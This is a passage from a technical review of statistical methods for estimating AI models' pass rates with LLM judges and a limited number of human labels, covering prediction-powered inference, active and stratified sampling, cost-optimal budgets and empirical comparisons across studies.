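The factor can also be far lower. It is never more than 1.125 for the judge described in the previous section, which answers 80% of the questions correctly and grades models that get all of those and some others right. For a model that is right 85% or 95% of the time, this judge would save less than 1% of the human labels.

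Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real models from the correlations in existing benchmarks. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B as judges, it was often well below two. It exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers and GPT-4 was the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The theorem does not cover judges that are stronger than the model they evaluate, but the experiments suggest that savings above two are rarer than the theorem alone implies.

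### High agreement with little information

The judge in the example pool agrees with people on 90% of the answers, more often than the model gives a good answer. The theorem therefore does not apply, but the factor is still only 1.78. A judge with about the same agreement rate can save nothing. If people pass 95% of a model's answers and a judge fails 5% of them at random, the judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time and has no bias, but its correlation with the human labels is zero.

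The judge's lack of bias doesn't help here because the evaluator doesn't know about it in advance. Checking for bias takes human labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that in such cases estimating the bias is as hard as estimating the pass rate directly. They prove that such a useless judge exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) reports a real case that comes close. GPT-5.2 judged 5,360 comparisons between an older version of GPT-4 and other models. It agreed with the human voters 72% of the time, but the correlation between its choices and theirs was only 0.18, which limits the factor to about 1.03. The older GPT-4 won 76% of the comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with the voters more often but had a correlation of zero.

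Youden's J is a better guide than agreement because it accounts for errors on good and bad answers separately. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge with a positive J, ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and J. In the example pool, these limits are 0.21 and 0.575, which give factors of 1.27 and 2.35. In their MMLU data, the actual factor was usually much closer to the lower limit.

### Ways around the limit

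The limit on savings depends on what the evaluator knows about each answer. A method that also uses the text of the questions and answers may be able to identify where the judge is reliable. Xu and Sun trained a simple classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 and the voter would choose the same winner. Their *filtered PPI* uses the judge's verdicts only where the classifier predicts agreement. It applies the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled comparisons, so the correction remains unbiased for any fixed filter. With 100 to 500 human labels in the estimate, PPI++ was only marginally better than human labels alone, while filtered PPI had a clearly lower mean squared error. But training the classifier also takes human labels, which an evaluator would have to include in the total.

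Savings can also exceed a factor of two when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could raise the ceiling from a factor of two to four. Judges are also more useful for evaluating weaker models, which developers may still choose because they are cheaper to run.

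Graded scores help too, because they preserve information that a pass-or-fail verdict loses. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama-3.1 405B as the judge. They scored each model's answer by the probability the judge assigned to it, rather than by whether it matched the judge's own answer. This improved the factor for every model. It rose slightly above two for Llama-3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version of the factor-of-two limit also applies to graded scores, so finer scores alone do not remove it when the judge is weaker than the model.

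The limit also assumes that every answer is equally likely to get a human label. A judge weaker than the model overall can be stronger in some subjects, and an evaluator could benefit from that by sampling each subject separately. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, the factor was higher in most subjects than for the test as a whole, but it never reached two. When those two models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama. These factors measure only what the judge adds within a subject, so they leave out the gain from sampling the subjects separately, which needs no judge, and any gain from labeling more answers in the subjects where the judge is least reliable.

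## How should the judge's scores decide which answers people label?

The active sampler in the first section took 310 easy and 190 hard answers from the example pool. That split follows from a rule in *active statistical inference*, which also adjusts the PPI correction for the unequal chances of selection.

### The active estimator

For each answer in the pool, the evaluator sets an inclusion probability π and flips a weighted coin that selects the answer with that probability. Let ξ be 1 if the coin selects the answer, so that a person labels it, and 0 if not. Zrnic and Candès estimate the target as

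estimate = average over the whole pool of [G + (H − G) × ξ/π]

Every answer contributes the judge's score, and a labelled answer also contributes a correction, H − G, weighted by the usual 1/π. If π is the same for every answer, this is PPI.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, take one answer. With probability π it contributes G + (H − G)/π, and with probability 1 − π it contributes G. Its average contribution is

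π × [G + (H − G)/π] + (1 − π) × G = G + (H − G) = H

The judge's score cancels, so the argument works for any judge, however bad. For example, a hard answer that the judge wrongly passes might have a 9.5% chance (π) of being labeled. It contributes 1 if nobody labels it and 1 − 1/0.095 ≈ −9.5 if somebody does. Over many repetitions, these contributions average to 0, the correct human label.

As before, the evaluator must know every π and keep it above zero. The evaluator must also fix an answer's score and π before seeing its human label, though both may depend on labels collected earlier for other answers.

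### The correction needs the weights too

The ordinary PPI correction, which subtracts the judge's plain average error on the labelled answers, can subtract too much when the evaluator has selected those answers actively. Suppose people label 310 easy and 190 hard answers. The judge's errors on the easy ones cancel out, and it wrongly passes 57 of the hard ones. Its average error is 57/500, or 11.4 points, so the estimate falls from 86% to 74.6%. The true bias is 6 points, so the evaluator has subtracted almost twice as much as they should.

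With weights, each of the 57 wrong passes counts about 10.5 times. Together they represent 600 wrong passes in the pool, or 6% of 10,000, and the estimate returns to 80%.

The judge's agreement rate also needs to be weighted. The judge agrees with people on 85.5% of the selected answers but on 90% of the pool, so an unweighted rate would understate its agreement.

### Which probabilities are best?

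The flip of the coin makes one answer's contribution vary around H with a variance of (H − G)² × (1/π − 1). This is zero if the judge is right, and large if the judge is wrong on an answer with a small π. Averaging over the pool gives Zrnic and Candès's formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = (1/N) × {Var(H) + average of [(H − G)² × (1/π − 1)]}

The Var(H) term is there because they treat the pool as a random sample from a larger set.

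The evaluator doesn't know (H − G)² in advance but may know its expected value, u, for answers of a given kind. For pass-or-fail verdicts, u is the chance that the judge is wrong. The task is then to make the average of u/π as small as possible with a fixed number of labels. Raising an answer's π slightly lowers its term at a rate of u/π². If that rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to the first would reduce the variance. At the best allocation, u/π² is therefore the same for every answer, which means that

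π is proportional to √u

In the example pool, the judge's chance of being wrong, u, is 5% for easy answers and 30% for hard ones, so √u is 0.224 and 0.548. The judge is six times as likely to be wrong on a hard answer, but under the rule a hard answer is only 2.4 times as likely to be labeled. With 500 labels, the chance of being labeled, π, is 3.9% for easy answers and 9.5% for hard ones, so on average people label about 310 easy and 190 hard answers.

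| Method | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error | Labels' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random | 400 | 100 | 1.79 points | 500 |
| PPI, random labels | 400 | 100 | 1.44 | 777 |
| Active, π proportional to √u | 310 | 190 | 1.31 | 928 |
| Active, π proportional to u | 200 | 300 | 1.44 | 777 |
| Active, halfway between equal π and π proportional to u | 300 | 200 | 1.31 | 927 |

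Most of the gain over human labels alone comes from the correction, and the active choice of answers adds about 150 labels' worth. (PPI was worth about 830 labels in the previous section. The figure is lower here because of the Var(H) term and because coin flips let the number of labels vary.)

Sampling answers in proportion to the error rate itself gains nothing over random sampling, whatever the judge or pool. It reduces the variance from the hard answers, but an equal increase from the easy ones cancels this out, because the few labels there get very large weights. The last row of the table shows that a rough version of the rule does almost as well as the exact one, since the variance changes slowly near the best allocation.

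The gain also depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. If the judge were wrong on 10% of both easy and hard answers, the best π would be the same for both, and active sampling would reduce to PPI.

### Fixing the number of labels

Coin flips select 500 answers only on average. In the example pool, the number typically differs from 500 by about 22, which is awkward for an evaluator with a fixed budget. The varying count also adds variance to the estimate. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, propose a replacement that survey statisticians have studied since the 1960s. The evaluator flips all the coins repeatedly until a round selects exactly the intended number of answers. The coins' probabilities must be adjusted slightly so that each answer has its intended selection probability π. A faster algorithm avoids the repeated flipping.

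Skalnes and Oberst prove that, in large samples, fixing the number of answers people label never increases the variance, whatever probabilities the evaluator chose. The benefit is zero if the judge's errors cancel out among answers that look alike to the evaluator, and it grows with the judge's bias. In the example pool, the standard error would fall from 1.31 to about 1.29 points. Fixing the number within each group, at 310 easy and 190 hard, would lower it to about 1.25, because the judge's average bias on hard answers would add no sampling error.

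Coin flips add much more error without a judge. If the evaluator selected each answer with a probability of 5% and counted each human label 20 times, the standard error would be 3.9 points, compared with 1.79 for an ordinary average of 500 human labels, because just 22 extra labels would raise the estimated pass rate by about 3.5 points. The active estimator can also use the weight λ from PPI++, by replacing G with λG. Gligorić and colleagues choose λ so that the estimate is at least as precise as with λ = 0, which ignores the judge. With coin flips, this guarantee is weaker than matching the precision of the ordinary average, because λ = 0 gives the 3.9-point standard error. In the example pool, the best λ is 0.94, which also lowers the standard error to about 1.29 points.

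The best allocation would be different again for a stratified human mean, which uses the judge's scores only to form groups. It would depend on how much the human labels vary within each group, not on how often the judge is wrong. With the easy and hard answers as the groups, the best split is about 355 labels for easy answers and 145 for hard ones. An evaluator therefore has to choose the estimator before choosing which answers people label.

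### Where does the error estimate come from?

The example assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's error rate for each kind of answer. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it.

Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose this score, g, is *calibrated*, so that people pass 80% of the answers scored 0.8, for example. If the estimate uses g as the judge's score, its expected squared error is g(1 − g), the quantity Angelopoulos and colleagues use in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. The labeling rate should be proportional to the square root of this error, so an answer with a g of 0.6 should get a label about five times as often as one with a g of 0.99.

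There are several ways to get such a probability from a language model. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues used the probabilities that a Mistral model assigned to the possible verdicts as its next word, and asked a Qwen model to write its probabilities as numbers. Because the judges compared two answers, the researchers scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of position.

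When the estimate uses a pass-or-fail verdict, the chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is a calibrated probability of a pass. Zrnic and Candès set their uncertainty measure to twice this chance and sample in proportion to it. Because this rule uses the error rate instead of its square root, on its own it would be no better than choosing answers at random, even with perfect calibration. But they mix it with equal probabilities for all answers, half and half by default when labels arrive one at a time, and the table shows that such a mixture can come very close to the best rule. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, mention √(p(1 − p)) as an alternative.

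The error model that Gligorić and colleagues use, described in the first section, instead starts from the confidence that the language model states when prompted again after its verdict. They prefer stated confidence because training on human feedback can make a model's internal word probabilities overconfident. The error model predicts the squared error, and π is proportional to the square root of that prediction. They retrain the error model about every 50 or 100 texts.

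The error model can use other information too. Zrnic and Candès suggest training one on past data to predict the absolute size of the judge's error. They suggest keeping that data separate from the judge's training data, because a model looks more accurate on examples it has already seen. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) covers questions on which groups of people disagree. Its method predicts the language model's error from the annotator's demographic profile and assigns more of the labelling to groups whose views the language model predicts badly.

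Disagreement between judges is another possible signal. *Metric Match* uses the scores of several judges to select texts for annotation, although it aims to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human ones rather than the average quality of the texts. Disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the judges share.

A poor error estimate makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the evaluator weights by the probabilities actually used. The main danger is a very small π on an answer that the judge gets wrong. Mixing in some equal probability sets a minimum for π, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) chooses the proportions to limit this danger. An evaluator can also use the judge's confidence only to form strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the confidence doesn't need to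 be calibrated for this, as long as it separates answers with different pass rates.

### When the judge costs money too

So far, we have assumed that the judge scores the whole pool for free. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask how an evaluator should split a budget between judge scores, which cost c_g each, and human labels, which cost c_h each. They assume an endless supply of answers, so the evaluator must also decide how many to have judged, and each judged answer leaves less money for labels.

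The simplest policy gives every judged answer the same chance of a human label. Let ū be the average of u and let V be the variance of H. The best chance is

√[(c_g / c_h) × ū / (V − ū)]

The best labelling rate rises with the judge's price and with its error. In the example pool, ū is 0.10 and V is 0.16. Suppose a human label costs $10, a judge's score costs 10 cents and the budget is $5,000, which would buy 500 human labels without a judge. The best rate is then 12.9%, and the budget covers judge scores for about 3,590 answers and human labels for 464 of them. The standard error is 1.52 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 690 human labels, or $6,900.

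The active policy makes the chance depend on the answer:

π = γ√u, but never more than 1

As long as no probability reaches 1, γ is √[(c_g / c_h) / (V − ū)]. With the same prices, the probability of labelling an answer, π, is 9.1% for easy answers and 22.4% for hard ones. The judge scores about 3,910 answers and people label 461 of them. The resulting standard error is 1.40 points, about what 820 human labels would give without the judge. The active policy pays for about 320 more judge scores than the fixed rate does, and slightly fewer human labels.

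If a judge's score cost $2, π would reach 1 for the hard answers, and people would label all of them. At higher prices, the evaluator has to recalculate γ for the other answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this with an error threshold. People label every answer above it, while answers below it follow the √u rule with a γ that accounts for the cost of labeling those above. No formula gives the best threshold, but a computer can try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest expected error for the budget. Zrnic and Candès's version of the rule does not cap probabilities at 1.

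With a bad enough judge, the best policy is to have people label everything. For the fixed-rate policy, this happens when

ū ≥ V × c_h / (c_h + c_g)

For a very cheap judge, the condition is roughly that its average squared error is at least as large as V, the variance of the human labels. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time has an average squared error of 0.1, so it meets the condition if people pass 95% of the answers, which makes V only 0.0475. Its scores might still be of some use when weighted by λ.

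In the example pool, the condition holds only if a judge's score costs at least 60% as much as a human label. This threshold makes the judge look more useful than it is, because the formula includes the cost of the judge's scores even when people label every answer and the judge isn't needed. Compared with labeling every answer without the judge, the fixed-rate policy stops saving money when a judge's score costs about 12% as much as a human label, and the active policy does at about 21%.

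At the other extreme, a judge can be so cheap that the pool runs out of answers to score. If a score cost one cent, the active policy would have the judge score about 13,000 answers, more than the example pool contains. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave this case to future work, but a sensible response is to have the judge score the whole pool and spend the rest of the money on labels, using the √u rule to choose which answers people label.

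All these policies depend on V and u, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate them either from similar comparisons between other models or from the first 200 answers, which they have people label.

### Drawing answers one at a time

An evaluator who goes through the answers in a fixed order, flipping a coin to decide whether to label each one, cannot go back to an answer they skipped. If the whole pool is available from the start, the evaluator can instead pick the next answer from all the unlabeled ones and update the probabilities after every label. *Active testing*, introduced in the first section, works this way.

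The usual estimator is LURE, the "levelled unbiased risk estimator" of Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. "Risk" here means average loss, so for pass-or-fail labels it is natural to count failures: the loss L is 1 if people fail the answer and 0 if they pass it. Suppose the evaluator will label M of the N answers, and let q be the probability of drawing a particular answer on draw m. That answer's weight is

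v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

and the estimate is the average of v × L over the M labelled answers.

Before draw m, N − m + 1 answers remain. If all of them are equally likely to come next, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An answer that was more likely to be drawn than under equal chances gets a weight below 1, and a less likely one gets a weight above 1. The first bracket keeps an answer's average weight the same whether it was drawn early or late. It also shrinks the adjustments as M approaches N, so when people have labelled the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the exact average.

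For LURE, the best q is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. In the example pool, hard answers fail six times as often as easy ones, so a hard answer is again 2.4 times as likely to be drawn. On the first of 500 draws, an easy answer gets a weight of about 1.28 and a hard one about 0.55.

LURE uses predictions to choose the answers but not to correct the average. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add that step. They replace L with

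L − λ × (judge's loss on this answer − judge's average loss over the pool)

where the judge's loss is 1 if the judge fails the answer. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased, and with λ = 0 it is plain LURE. The best q is now proportional to the typical size of this whole expression. An answer that people are likely to fail no longer needs a high chance of selection if the judge is likely to fail it too.

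On the example pool, with 500 labels and known error rates, LURE would have a standard error of about 1.59 points. The judge's scores, with λ = 1, would reduce it to about 1.22. (Both figures ignore the small gain from the finite pool.)

These figures depend on counting failures. If the evaluator applied the same formula to passes, the expression would be 0.86 for every answer the judge gets right, so its size would be a poor guide to where the judge errs. The rule would slightly favour the easy answers, and the standard error would be about 1.36 points, hardly better than PPI with a random sample. When most answers pass, the evaluator should count failures and subtract the result from 100%.

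Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two sets of images, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions each. It nearly always had a lower median squared error than LURE or random sampling. On the image sets, LURE alone did worse than random sampling, probably because the model that guided its choices predicted the losses badly. The correction left less variation for the weights to magnify, so poorly guided choices increased the error less. The paper also derives confidence intervals for both methods, which earlier work on active testing had largely neglected. None of the experiments used a language model as a judge, so they do not show how much the method would save in evaluating generated text.

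Whether a fixed λ helps depends on the judge. If the judge's losses vary about as much as the human ones, λ = 1 helps when the correlation between the corrected and correcting parts of the estimate is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 when it is above 0.25. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the labels accumulate.

Wu and colleagues combine the one-at-a-time draws with the original active estimator. After each draw, they calculate an estimate for the pool from the labels collected so far, the predictions for all the other answers, and a correction of (H − G)/q for the answer just drawn. The final estimate is the unweighted average of these estimates. The correction contains only the judge's error, so it makes no difference whether the evaluator counts passes or failures. The predictions can improve as labels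 arrive without biasing the result. Across eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than coin flips in a fixed order, but the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt compared with simpler methods such as PPI.

An evaluator who collects labels one by one may want to stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals can then lose their stated coverage, because it is calculated for a number of labels fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the judge's scores to guide which answers people label and constructs intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops.

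### Choosing among several judges

An evaluator may have a cheap judge and an expensive, more accurate one. Lee and colleagues' rule requires unbiased judges, but an estimate corrected by human labels does not, so the evaluator can choose judges by whether they reduce the remaining variance enough to justify their price.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allocates the budget across the pool as a whole, without accounting for which answers are hard. It uses a small labelled sample or an earlier dataset to estimate how strongly the judges' scores vary with the human labels and with one another. From these estimates, it calculates how many answers each combination of judges should score and how much weight each score should get, while staying within the budget. In the paper's experiments, the method relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget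 was small and added better ones as the budget grew.

In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each answer which judges to call and how likely a person is to label it. For every combination of judges, a model predicts the error that will remain after their scores are combined. The method then picks the combination with the best balance between price and remaining error, and sets the chance of a human label in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. An expensive judge is worth calling only if its better score saves more on human labels than the call costs. The error models run before any judge has scored the answer, so they use features that are easy to compute, such as the answer's length.

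In one of their tests, two Nemotron models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, checked AI-written summaries of laboratory results against patients' records. The method could produce narrower confidence intervals than methods with a single judge, but how much narrower depended on the prices, the budget and the pattern of errors. The correct labels in this test came from records the researchers had deliberately altered, not from clinicians. The method needs an initial set of fully labelled answers to train its error models, and Brawand and colleagues do not count those labels in the budget.

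## How many human labels does active selection save in practice?

In experiments on real data, using a judge's scores to correct the estimate or to group the answers saved many human labels. Actively choosing which answers people label usually saved far fewer additional labels, and on some datasets it made the estimate worse.

### A 60% saving, with a model in place of the human

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the cost-optimal policies from the previous section with a baseline that uses no judge and an expensive label for every answer. They also tested the fixed-rate policy, which corrects the judge with labels on randomly chosen answers. The gap between the fixed-rate and active policies shows how much active selection contributes.

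In the first test, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The expensive labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people. Gemini judged each comparison ten times, five with the answers in each order, and the majority verdict counted as the true label. The cheap judge was Gemma-3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on comparisons between other models.

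The active policy reached a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the baseline's budget. This modest precision takes at most 100 labels without a judge, so the policy saved the cost of 60 labels or fewer. The relative saving was larger for more precise estimates. But the fixed-rate policy did almost as well, so most of the saving came from correcting the judge.

The policies' settings came from comparisons between other models, and the labeling budget did not count the labels for those comparisons. With settings estimated from the first 200 comparisons instead, both policies still beat the baseline, but by smaller margins in squared error.

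They also built a version of the test in which difficulty varied more, by keeping only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of the judge's estimated uncertainty. On this version, the active policy did clearly better than the fixed rate. Its total saving over the baseline at the same precision was about 50%, somewhat less than on the full set.

### Human labels and the limits of perfect knowledge

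The second test used human labels for attributed question answering, in which a system answers a question and cites a document as evidence. People passed an answer if it was correct and the cited document supported it. The judge was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to recognise whether one text supports another. Both policies beat the baseline, but the active policy was only slightly better than the fixed-rate one.

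Angelopoulos and colleagues also calculated how well an "oracle" policy would do if it chose items based on the judge's actual error on every answer. It often did much better than the real active policy, and they take this as a reason to work on better estimates of a judge's uncertainty.

However, the oracle's results overstate what such work could achieve. If a judge gives an answer a 0.8 chance of passing, its squared error is 0.04 if people pass the answer and 0.64 if they fail it. Anyone who knows the score and the error can therefore work out the human label, so an error model that good would make human labels unnecessary.

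The gain was small on two further datasets, for different reasons. On ImageNet, where an image classifier's confidence served as the judge, the active policy and the fixed rate were both far better than the baseline. The active policy was no better than the fixed rate, although the oracle did much better. On Seahorse, which contains summaries in several languages, even the oracle saved little, because the judge was weak everywhere and the evaluator could not rely on it for any large group of answers.

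### Separating sampling from estimation

The main baseline in these tests ignores the judge's scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* examines how much active selection and correction add when the baseline already uses the scores in a simple way. Liu and colleagues took datasets with a human label for every item, hid the labels and revealed only those that a method requested. Because they knew the full-pool average, they could measure each method's error over many repetitions.

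Three of the datasets contain human preferences between two answers: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). A Mistral model and a Qwen model judged every pair. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Its labels are majority votes of five people on whether the evidence supports the answer, and its automatic scores come from AutoAIS, an existing tool.

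In the main experiments, people labelled a quarter of each pool. The reference method was the stratified human mean, with ten score strata and labels allocated in proportion to stratum size. If a dataset had natural groups, such as types of task, each group got its own ten strata. Liu and colleagues then changed this method in one way at a time by removing the score strata, adding a correction based on the scores, or moving labels between strata.

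The table shows the resulting changes in mean squared error for the three preference datasets and for three of the 19 systems. A minus sign means a smaller error.

| Dataset and judge or system | Grouping by score | Best linear correction after grouping | Score-guided allocation after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Mistral | −18% | −1.3% | −0.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen | −29% | −3.5% | +2.8% |
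| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | −7% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen | −14% | −1.4% | +3.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | −30% | −3.3% | −3.0% |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | −38% | −1.5% | −7.1% |
| AttributedQA, system RTR-2 | −64% | −4.7% | −49.5% |
| AttributedQA, system Post-7 | −66% | −2.2% | −32.6% |
| AttributedQA, system RTR + rerank | −32% | −4.3% | +51.3% |

Grouping gives most of the gain in nearly every row. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, 504 labels spread over score groups were as precise as about 710 labels chosen without grouping. On Chatbot Arena with the Mistral judge, 717 grouped labels were only as precise as about 755 ungrouped ones. The gains were larger on AttributedQA. With 50 labels per system, grouping cut the squared error by 32% to 66% across the 19 systems, making the 50 labels equivalent to between 72 and 135 randomly chosen ones.

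To check that the scores caused these gains, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random among the items and formed the strata again, and the gains disappeared.

### Why correction adds so little after grouping

On the preference datasets, a linear correction without score strata cut the squared error by 5% to 38%, and score strata without the correction cut it by 7% to 38%. The two methods are nearly interchangeable because stratified sampling prevents samples with unusually high or low scores, while the correction adjusts for them afterward.

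In the example pool, the gains from stratifying by the judge's verdict and from PPI++ overlap completely. Suppose the evaluator puts the 8,600 answers that the judge passes in one stratum and the 1,400 that it fails in another, then divides 500 labels between them in proportion to size. The stratified human mean has a standard error of 1.34 points, the same as PPI++ with the best weight. Adding a PPI++ correction to the stratified mean would change nothing, because the judge gives every answer in a stratum the same verdict.

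With graded scores, answers in the same stratum still differ a little, so a correction can use some remaining information. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction using all the human labels, including ones a real evaluator would not have. This correction lowered the squared error by 1.00% to 5.27%.

Estimating the correction can lose more precision than the correction gains. A version designed to limit this problem always raised the error on the preference datasets, though by less than 1%. On AttributedQA, the change in error ranged from a 2.5% decrease to a 0.4% increase. Estimating a separate weight for each stratum raised the error on the preference datasets by 3% to 9%. Three methods that allow a curved relation between scores and labels did not do much better than the stratified mean either.

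More strata are not always better. With only 100 labels on HelpSteer3, using ten strata for each of the four task types left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each. With the Qwen judge, five strata per type gave a slightly lower error than ten.

### When does unequal allocation help?

For a stratified human mean, the best way to allocate labels is Neyman's rule, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. Liu and colleagues predicted that standard deviation from the judge's probabilities and reallocated the labels accordingly, without changing the strata or the estimator.

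The squared error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. The largest decrease was for RTR-2, whose answers in the five lowest-scoring strata all received the same human label. Extra labels in those strata add no information, so the evaluator can safely use them elsewhere. The largest increase occurred because AutoAIS gave confident scores to a group of answers whose human labels varied.

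Even a perfect allocation would not have helped much on the preference datasets. Liu and colleagues calculated that it would cut the error by 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% or 11% on HelpSteer3, depending on the judge. On AttributedQA, it would cut the error by 8% to 69%.

This is because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail label changes little when the pass rate is in the middle of its range. It is 0.50 in a stratum where people pass half the answers and 0.43 where they pass three quarters, so the two strata should have nearly the same labelling rate. Where people pass 99%, it is only 0.10, so the labelling rate should be a fifth of that in the first stratum. Unequal allocation is therefore worthwhile when the scores can identify answers whose human label is almost certain. They can do this for many of the AttributedQA systems, but much less often when people choose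 between two chatbot answers.

The effects were also smaller with fewer labels. At 50 labels per AttributedQA system instead of 250, the changes ranged from a 29% cut to a 28% rise. Every stratum had to keep at least two labels, which left the rule fewer to reallocate. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the gain fell from 7.1% to 2.6% when people labelled 5% of the pool instead of 25%.

### Active inference against a stronger baseline

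Liu and colleagues also tested complete active methods, including the robust version of active statistical inference. This method uses a small pilot to set how much selection depends on the judge's uncertainty, then assigns each remaining answer its own probability of being selected. They compared it with two baselines on AttributedQA, with a limit of 250 labels per system.

The first baseline was a uniform control, which used the same pilot and correction but gave all the remaining answers an equal chance of selection. Robust active inference had a squared error 2% to 28% lower than this control for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat the second baseline, the stratified human mean, for only four systems.

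These results are compatible because the uniform control was a weak method. Its squared error was 12% to 32% higher than that of the stratified mean, partly because it used 32 labels for an unnecessary pilot. Active selection had to make up this difference before it could outperform grouping.

A version of the original active inference method that never exceeds the budget beat the stratified mean for seven systems. The robust version controls only the expected number of labels, and it used more than 250 in about 48% of runs. Comparing the robust version with a stratified mean that had the same number of labels did not change the count of four.

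On the preference datasets, the squared error of robust active inference was 6% to 32% higher than that of the stratified mean. Selecting answers actively within the score strata, with LURE weights and the same number of labels per stratum, changed the error by only −1% to +2% on the preference datasets and −5% to +1% on AttributedQA.

### How both studies can be right

The 60% saving and the win for only four of 19 systems are measured against different baselines. The 60% figure compares an active pipeline with labels alone, so it includes everything the judge contributes. The four wins are over a method that already uses the judge's scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found little difference between active and random labelling on AttributedQA and on the full set of Arena comparisons when both used the judge's scores.

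The two studies even seem to have evaluated the same system. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the best "retrieve-and-read" system in AttributedQA, which is probably the one Liu and colleagues call RTR + rerank. For that system, robust active inference's squared error was only 2% lower than its uniform control's.

The budgets also differ. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume an endless supply of answers, which they imitate by drawing repeatedly from the same dataset, so an evaluator can gain precision by paying for more of the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues treat the scores as free and the pool as fixed, so an evaluator can gain precision only by using the human labels better.

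The source of the labels probably matters most for the Arena results. Gemma had been trained to imitate the model whose verdicts counted as correct, and the budget did not include the labels used for that training. The training also helps explain how the saving could exceed the factor-of-two limit discussed earlier, since a specially trained judge is one of the exceptions. Liu and colleagues used the votes of real Arena users and judges without such training, and grouping cut the squared error by only 7% to 14%. The studies also compared different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

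The gain from active selection depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. Suppose the judge in the example pool were wrong on 1% of the easy answers and 46% of the hard ones, instead of 5% and 30%. It would still agree with people on 90% of the pool, and 500 randomly chosen labels with PPI would still be worth 777. But the best active sample would be worth about 1,620 labels instead of 928.

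Angelopoulos and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations. They also point out that with pass-or-fail labels, the more accurate a judge is, the less its error rate can vary between answers, which limits what active selection can add. Active selection therefore helps most with a judge that is nearly always right on one recognisable part of the pool and often wrong on another.

### Active testing with an answer key

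Three studies of active testing report label savings of between a fifth and two fifths. Their labels were the datasets' own correct answers, and they used a model's uncertainty only to choose items. No judge graded the answers, so the results measure the benefit of selection without any effect from judge errors.

Berrada and colleagues estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models on text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A second model, the surrogate, predicted the label of every text from a few worked examples. Texts on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed were more likely to be sampled, and LURE weights corrected for these unequal selection probabilities.

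Active selection reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. This corresponds to saving about a third of the labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. The method failed in one case on SST-2, a set of film reviews with many wrong labels.

They also tried filling in the missing labels with the surrogate's predictions when computing the estimate, which is close to using a judge without human correction. This did well in one test but was otherwise much less accurate than using the surrogate only to choose which items to label.

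Estimating log loss may have made large savings easier to achieve. Log loss is very high when a model is confident and wrong, so a few items can dominate the average. Finding these unusual items matters less when estimating a pass rate, because it has no such extreme values.

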